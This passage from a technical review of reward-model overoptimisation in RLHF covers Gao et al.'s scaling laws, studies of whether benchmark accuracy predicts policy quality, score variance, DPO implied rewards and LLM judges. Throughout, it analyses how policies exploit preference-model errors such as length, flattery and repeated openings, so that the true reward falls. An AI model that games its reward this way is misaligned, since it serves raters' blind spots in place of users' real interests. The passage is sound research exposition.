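Independence is the weaker assumption. Errors due to length, flattery or confident tone depend on what an answer is like, and so does its true reward. Even errors that average zero at every level of true reward can cause trouble. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The preference model is exactly right about answers with a true reward above 1 or below −1, and its errors on the rest are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers. Selecting for ever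 higher scores brings the average true reward to 1 at most, when it would grow without limit under perfect scores. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the highest scores favour the upper end of the middling range.)

Unequal spread can even reverse the effect of optimisation. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, best-of-n first improves accuracy and then destroys it. If $m$ is the gap between the two means and $s$ the gap between the two standard deviations, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when the number of draws is roughly

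$$n^* = e^{m^2/2s^2}.$$

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 draws if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, and at about 7 draws if it is 1.5. Both tails are light, so light tails alone do not prevent the crossover.

### Overoptimisation with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimisation by training a series of policies against an early version of their preference model for summaries, using different values of $\beta$. They then asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse, even though the preference model predicted that they were improving. Under the strongest optimisation, the model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

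The researchers compared this with optimising for ROUGE, an older measure that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, using best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws. Summary quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they optimised for ROUGE than when they optimised for any of their preference models. So the preference models, despite their known faults, could be optimised further than ROUGE before quality fell.

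When a best-of-n policy and a reinforcement learning policy had the same average score, raters judged them about equally good, although the reinforcement learning policy was much further from the starting policy in KL divergence. Later work confirmed this finding.

### Curves against a gold reward model

Human ratings are too expensive for the thousands of measurements that a precise curve requires. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a gold reward model, a large preference model that stands in for the true reward. They chose the 6-billion-parameter preference model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human choices. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always in favour of the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then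 optimised policies against these smaller models. They could use the gold model to score the policies' answers at any point during optimisation.

In every case the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it follows

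$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constant $a$ describes the initial improvement, and $b$ describes the rate at which errors reduce it. Both constants differ between preference models and between the two methods.

The peaks follow from setting the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (The caption of one graph in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but this is the position of the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b - b \ln d$, which is zero at

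$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \text{where } R(d) = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

A best-of-n policy loses all of its gain once its KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Larger preference models were more robust. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same at every size, and $b$ fell steadily as the preference model grew. Small changes in $b$ matter a lot because $b$ appears in an exponent. For example, if $a$ is 1, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

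More data also helped, but preference models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons was much better.

The formulas are fits to data, and nobody has derived them from theory. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it must be wrong for very small changes. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

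Optimisation affects individual questions more erratically than averages over many questions show. In one example, a small preference model chose among a policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it chose "A sponge". From 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which the gold model scored well below the sponge, and it chose the same sentence from 1,000. From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes.

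Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that it did not measurably improve the gold reward a policy reached at a given KL divergence. A policy with a penalty moved along the same curve but stopped sooner, much as if the developers had ended the run early. The penalty did raise the preference model's score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and Ackermann and colleagues' tests of periodic resets suggest that some ways of using the penalty work better.

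If the penalty only decides where on the curve training ends, its usefulness depends on knowing where the peak is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a stopping rule that provably ends training before the true reward starts to fall, and tests it on general reinforcement learning problems. Language model developers without a gold model would have to collect new human ratings to find the peak, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

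Fresh ratings can also move the peak. Suppose the developers retrain the preference model $k$ times along the way, and each stage covers a distance of $d/k$. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d) + b\,d \ln k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for very large $k$, but it gives a reason for the weekly updates Bai and colleagues made.

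These curves don't obviously fit with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues prove that if the errors were normal and independent of the gold reward, the gold reward would always rise with the score. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the comparison data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, since whatever makes an answer score far too high may also make it bad. They add that OpenAI's preference models may instead have had heavier tails than the public ones. No experiment has settled which explanation is correct.

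### A recent test with language models as judges

Newer preference models have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two short stories is better, then used these judges to train story-writing policies by DPO on freshly written pairs. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the votes of Reddit users. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge of the same size that reasons before giving its verdict, reached a gold rating of 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. Given that gap, the gold model would be expected to prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time.

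Across eight matched pairs of runs, the gold rating fell from its peak by an average of 60 points with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning and 130 points with reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the larger drop.

Larger policies reached their peak sooner when the judge reasoned. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and the one with 4 billion at around step 320, while two smaller ones were still near their best when the measurements ended. Gao and colleagues had found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results could be right, since a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

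Weaker penalties gave better results in this study. Over runs of about 250 steps with a verdict-only judge, the best gold rating rose from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$. Both policies were still close to their starting points, so the runs probably ended before overoptimisation began, and they are weak evidence of how safe a small $\beta$ is in longer training.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

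Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

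$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit is the smaller of two bounds. The first, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the gain from perfect scores in the normal example above, so it would hold even for a developer who knew every true reward. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of these, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the mean. The researchers also construct cases in which a policy reaches a fixed fraction of the limit, with or without noise in the labels.

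This suggests a KL budget of about $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one risks overoptimisation for no benefit. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget would be at most about 13 nats. This figure is somewhat doubtful because it rests on the assumption that a comparison between two answers carries no information about a third. Real preference models are useful because they generalise from the answers in the comparisons to similar answers.

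The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and preference models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection, drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy, paired the answers, and used the gold model to label the better answer in each pair. They trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each preference model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts with any $n$ up to 8,192, then did the same for the exponential formula. In four of the ten settings, they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

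The table shows how well four formulas fit the best-of-n results in three of the ten settings. A value of 1 would mean the formula explains all the variation in the peak.

| Preference model | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

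Growth is clearly much slower than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The choice between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ is less certain, because the two formulas give nearly the same curve between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger preference models with exact labels. For the smallest model the tests cannot distinguish them, and $\log M$ fits slightly better when the labels are noisy.

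The two formulas diverge for larger datasets. If the gain grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If it grows like $\log M$, the same increase doubles the gain. Both figures leave out the constant that the fitted curves include. Returns diminish quickly under either formula, and doubling a set of 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 3% under the first and 5% under the second.

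The researchers leave policy training and human raters to future work. Like Gao and colleagues, they treat the gold model's output as the truth, which leaves out the raters' own errors. Gao and colleagues' gold model was trained on human choices, so if its raters liked flattery or padding, more of either would count as a real improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

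Gold models can also be plainly wrong. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the sentence about potholes above "A sponge". In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, when a policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a reader would notice it after a handful of stories. With real users, the true reward may therefore start to fall earlier than it does on the gold curves. Even the human test by Stiennon and colleagues could have missed part of the decline, because any mistake its raters shared with the people who supplied the comparisons would have counted as good judgement.

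## Whether a more accurate preference model gives a better system

Developers choosing a preference model usually compare accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which a model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. The best-known public test is *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

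Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six parts, a model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth part, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the right answers' scores differ less from each other than from the wrong answers' scores.

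Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest average in the paper is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5% when used as a judge.

Matching people's tastes is harder still, partly because people disagree with one another. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. The best scalar preference model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of language models agreed with 68.6%.

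### The case for the most accurate model

The usual argument for using the preference model with the highest benchmark accuracy has two premises. The first is that benchmark accuracy measures how closely a model's scores follow the true reward. The second is that a policy gains more true reward when it trains on scores that follow the true reward more closely.

The second premise is exactly right in one simple case. Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's answers are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the preference model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation $\tau$. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use these assumptions to relate accuracy to overoptimisation. They solve their equations numerically, but there is a closed form. On pairs of the starting policy's answers, the accuracy is

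$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma}{\tau},$$

where $\pi$ is the number, not the policy. Combining this with the earlier formula for normal errors, the gain in true reward at a KL divergence of $K$ nats is

$$\sigma \,\sin\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)\,\sqrt{2K}.$$

A preference model with 66% accuracy therefore gets 48% of the gain that perfect scores would give, one with 75% accuracy gets 71%, and one with 90% accuracy gets 95%. More accuracy always helps here, but each further increase helps less. Real errors are not independent of the true reward, as the biases towards length and flattery show, so experiments are needed to find out how far these results hold in practice.

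### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Benchmarks test a preference model on answers from other models, but during training the preference model scores answers from the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained five preference models on choices made by the same gold model, varying only how many of the answers came from the starting policy. The model trained only on the policy's answers was 66.0% accurate on such answers and 63.0% accurate on answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was 58.7% and 76.2% accurate, respectively. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would rank the second model above the first, which is the wrong order for someone planning to train that policy.

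Benchmark scores can also reflect different preferences from those of the system's users. Frick and colleagues tested this by training nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different preference model. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the answer each preference model ranked highest with another picked at random, then trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes between these policies and three unmodified models. The best policy had a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

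Accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. *RewardBench* scores correlated with them negatively, but the researchers had picked the nine preference models from the benchmark's high scorers, so it may still identify bad models. The 0.77 is uncertain because the researchers found this predictor by comparing many predictors, and because with only nine models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

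Using votes as the standard has a more basic problem. In this experiment, votes from one site predicted later votes on the same site. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters there tend to prefer answers that agree with invalid moral claims, so a preference model could predict their votes well and still train a policy that flatters people.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen and colleagues tested the second premise with ten preference models, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but each trained with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model served once as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect models, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much gold reward a policy gained by training on the imperfect model, as a fraction of what it gained by training on the gold model.

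The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. So accuracy helps, but policies trained on about equally accurate models could still get very different results. Calibration predicted the results much less well. In a comparison of several measures on prompts with five answers each, expected calibration error had a correlation with the result of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy.

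*R-Align* (2026) gives a more dramatic example with generative reward models. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, performed about equally well on three benchmarks, and the researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. (Qwen3-14B's 87.9% on *RewardBench 2* comes from a pairwise version of the test, so it does not beat the 84.1% above.)

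*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim that a more accurate preference model can produce a worse system. The researchers trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using preference models saved at different points in training. Separate preference models judged relevance, factuality and completeness, and for all three, the best language model was trained with a preference model of moderate accuracy. The researchers suggest that the most accurate preference models encourage overfitting.

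This is weak evidence for a paradox. The independent models that graded the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best of the models under test, so grading errors could hide a real advantage. Picking the best result from many runs also favours preference models of middling accuracy. If 20 preference models were equally good for training, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in 20.

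### Score variance and learning speed

Razin and colleagues proved that learning is slow when scores are close together, which better explains how an accurate preference model can give poor results. This happens because reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The relevant quantity, which accuracy does not measure, is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random.

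Suppose a policy has four plausible answers to a prompt and almost never writes gibberish. Two preference models score the answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Exact model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 25% | 2 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| C | 25% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| D | 25% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The exact model orders all ten possible pairs correctly. The rough model reverses B, C and D, so its accuracy is 70%. If the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, a small training step raises the average true reward $v$ in proportion to

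$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)\big(v(x,y) - \bar v\big),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ are the policy's current averages. The sum is 0.003 for the exact model and 0.019 for the rough one, so the policy at first learns six times as fast from the less accurate model. The ideal policy shows the same thing. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average true reward rises from 1.5 to only 1.62 with the exact model, but to 2.85 with the rough one.

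The rough model works here because it ranks the best answer first. If it had ranked D first, the policy would have learned to give the worst of the four plausible answers. A much smaller $\beta$ would let the exact model match the rough one, though developers normally use one value for all prompts. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which would also remove the exact model's disadvantage in this example. However, Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

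They prove that, for any starting policy of this simple kind, a perfectly accurate preference model can make learning arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it fast. To test the idea on a real network, they squeezed the gold model's scores together without changing their order, then compared the result with the five trained preference models described above. On a common scale, the squeezed model's scores had a variance of 0.11, the gold model's 0.26, and the trained models' between 0.31 and 0.63. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy gained gold reward much more slowly from the squeezed model than from less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the trained preference models worked better than training with the gold model itself.

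Across the six models, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures depend heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers built to separate the two properties. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because gold reward levels off sooner with an imperfect preference model and can start to fall.

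High variance does not help if a preference model ranks responses badly. In a second experiment, with four public preference models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest *RewardBench* score, 65.4. Policies trained on it increased the reward it gave them more than policies trained on the other models did, but they did not make the largest gain in gold reward. The best preference model varied from policy to policy, so no single leaderboard could have ranked the models correctly for every policy.

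### Errors that help

Some errors in a preference model speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one. Training increases an answer's weight in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose the excellent answer has a probability of 1% and a score of 1, the mediocre one has 20% and 0.8, and everything else scores −1. The average is −0.62, so the push is $0.01 \times 1.62 \approx 0.016$ for the excellent answer and $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$ for the mediocre one. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time.

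Suppose the preference model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, which an accuracy test would count as an error. The average then falls to −0.98. The push is 0.020 for the excellent answer and slightly negative for the mediocre one, so the policy moves directly toward the excellent answer.

Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores for very rare answers barely affect training over a fixed time. For the theorem to apply, the misjudged answers must be exponentially rarer as that time grows. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier example, in which one overrated answer in a thousand came to dominate a fully optimised policy.

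From this theory they derived a looser accuracy measure, which ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. They then trained four policies with each of 13 public preference models, using another model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. This test is harder than the one by Wen and colleagues, whose preference models differed only in how many labels were wrong. Public models also differ in their data, base models and score variance, and developers must choose between such models.

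### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and matching families

*RewardBench 2* compares the two main uses of a preference model. For best-of-n, 113 preference models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on seven tasks was 0.87. The researchers chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that choosing among them mattered less.

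For reinforcement learning, they trained the same starting policy by PPO with each of 17 preference models. The table groups the models by how well they matched the policy and the training prompts. The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared within each column but not between the two. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

| Preference models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
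|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, same prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones built on Tulu, same prompts | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A low benchmark score predicted a bad result, but among the nine matched models with decent scores, accuracy made no visible difference. The best policy of all came from the model with the second-lowest score, and the correlation between score and policy quality within the group is about −0.26, which means little with nine models.

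The three preference models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results with best-of-16, yet with PPO they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. They evidently ranked the starting policy's answers well, so the cause of the small gains must be something best-of-16 does not test, such as the spacing of the scores or their reliability on answers that appear later in training. Weakening the KL penalty by lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap. The researchers did not report the variance of the scores, so Razin and colleagues' explanation is possible but untested here.

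"Different family" overstates this mismatch. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained network, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in later tuning. For technical reasons, the researchers used only preference models that share the policy's tokenizer, which ruled out more distant families such as Qwen. The result may therefore depend on tuning details that happen to matter for this policy.

Preference models from a different model family than the policy can work well when training uses only the order of their scores. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, training with InternLM2-7B-Reward raised the Llama policy's rating from 1178 to 1204, while training with Skywork's Llama-based preference model resulted in a rating of 1176. Their form of DPO used each preference model only to rank answers that the starting policy had written, so it avoided both uneven spacing between scores and unfamiliar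 answers.

### What to measure for each use

Accuracy is a good basis for choosing a preference model for best-of-n with a modest number of draws. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate model is always the best possible one in this setting, because only the order of the answers matters. Scores on the relevant part of a benchmark are especially useful. In *RewardBench 2*, scores on the mathematics part strongly predicted results on mathematics and coding tasks. The evidence comes from tests with 16 draws, and rare overrated answers become a much bigger danger with thousands of draws.

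When a preference model ranks answers for DPO, the best available guide to the resulting system's quality is how accurately the model predicts the choices of the people the system is meant to serve. Its weakest subject deserves particular attention, because Frick and colleagues found that accuracy in a preference model's worse categories (correlation up to 0.80) predicted the policy's rating slightly better than average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

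For reinforcement learning, accuracy is useful mainly for ruling out bad preference models. Developers can then check how widely each remaining model's scores vary across the policy's own answers to the training prompts. The choice of test pairs also matters. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted PPO results when the pairs compared a top answer with a middling one, and best predicted best-of-n results when they compared a middling answer with a poor one. This fits the earlier finding that strong optimisation depends on the highest scores.

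*RewardBench 2* recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to one's own starting policy instead of downloading the finished model. This avoids the mismatch seen with PPO but keeps any errors the policy and preference model share. No measurement made before training has reliably predicted reinforcement learning results across public preference models, so developers with two or three good candidates still need to do a short trial run with each and collect new human ratings of the resulting policies.

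## Systems without a separate preference model

Developers can train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a preference model. Most of the errors described so far remain, because this training uses the same comparisons and aims for the same policy.

### Fitting the policy directly

The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the ideal policy. Solved for the score, as in the earlier comparison of Gemma and Llama, that formula gives

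$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it cancels from the difference between two answers' scores:

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}.$$

The last step is to put this difference into the usual loss for a comparison:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{rejected} \mid x)}.$$

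This loss contains only the policy's own probabilities, so developers can minimise it by adjusting the policy's weights, without reinforcement learning. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ acts as an implied score, which is zero for every answer at the start, when $\pi = \pi_0$. Each training step then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implied scores rank the pair wrongly.

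In the earlier example, where the longer answer wins 65% of pairs, DPO therefore raises the odds of the longer answer by the same factor as training on a separate preference model would. With enough comparisons of every answer and a flexible enough network, the two methods have the same ideal policy, which reflects any bias in the raters' choices. They can differ only because real data and training fall short of this ideal.

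### The same rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation occurs without a separate preference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which have different loss functions. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset.

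For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost at once. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO, whose loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

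The curves fit the formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the reinforcement learning formula.

Response length was an obvious possible cause of the decline, and it explained more of the implied score in the smallest model than in the larger ones. However, adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. GPT-4's judgments were used in place of the true reward throughout, so its biases also affect the curves.

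Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to answers that raters never compared. In a version of their example, the starting policy gives two answers 49.5% of the time each and a third answer 1% of the time. Raters compare only the first two and split evenly. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the first two answers are equally likely, so a policy that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98% also minimizes it. At $\beta = 0.1$, that policy implies that the third answer is 0.85 points better than the others, although raters never compared it with them.

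In a small artificial test with one comparison between two sequences, all three methods made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. A separate preference model can also overrate an answer that was never compared. But its developers can score that answer before they train a policy, and reinforcement learning will produce the answer during training, when someone might notice it. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy.

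### Two kinds of scorer on unfamiliar answers

The implied score can also serve as a preference model. For example, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes using it to score individual tokens. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues compared implied scorers with ordinary preference models. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds on held-out pairs.

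| Training data | Test pairs | Separate preference model | Implied scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
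| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implied scorers did badly when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. In a simpler test, the researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained implied scorers and separate preference models to prefer the answers that agree. On paraphrases of those answers, the separate preference models were right every time, while the implied scorers were right about 2% of the time.

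The explanation lies in how one training step changes the score of an answer $y$ that is not in the data. Let $h$ be the network's internal summary of an answer, and suppose that training changes only the last layer. For a separate preference model, the change in score is proportional to

$$h(y) \cdot \big(h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected})\big).$$

In a separate preference model, if $y$ means much the same as the chosen answer, its summary is probably similar, so its score rises too, even if the two share no words. An implied score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose each answer is one token and "yes" is chosen over "no". The training step changes the output weights for only those two tokens, so "certainly" and "never" remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implied scorer stays at 50% accuracy on unseen tokens however long training lasts.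 With longer answers, raising the chosen answer's score can even lower the score of a paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues use a proof and an experiment to argue that implied scorers can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counters other researchers' suggestion that implied scorers are worse because they must learn both. The proof shows that a policy can put correct answers $\delta$ points ahead without raising their total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a one-point lead at $\beta = 0.1$, a correct answer that started at one in a billion could still be as rare as one in 45,000. In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implied scores were right on 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for a separate preference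 model, but it produced no correct cycles.

This account does not explain why implied scorers trained on chat were ten points better on mathematics and code, a question the researchers leave open. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had found a different pattern. The two kinds of scorer were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the separate one was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons on data from other sources, by 3 percentage points on average. How the two kinds compare evidently depends a great deal on the choice of test data.

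A policy can perform well even when its implied scorer is poor. In the summarisation experiments, the accuracy of DPO's implied scores had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. This accuracy matters more when developers use the scores to label new answers. Lin and colleagues gave a 2-billion-parameter policy two further rounds of DPO on new answers it had generated. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when a separate preference model picked the better answers, and to 11.1% when the implied scorer did.

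### Language models as judges

Developers can also prompt an existing language model to judge the answers instead of training a scorer. Such a judge has no comparison data from which to inherit biases, but it can share the policy's errors, as can a preference model built on the same base model.

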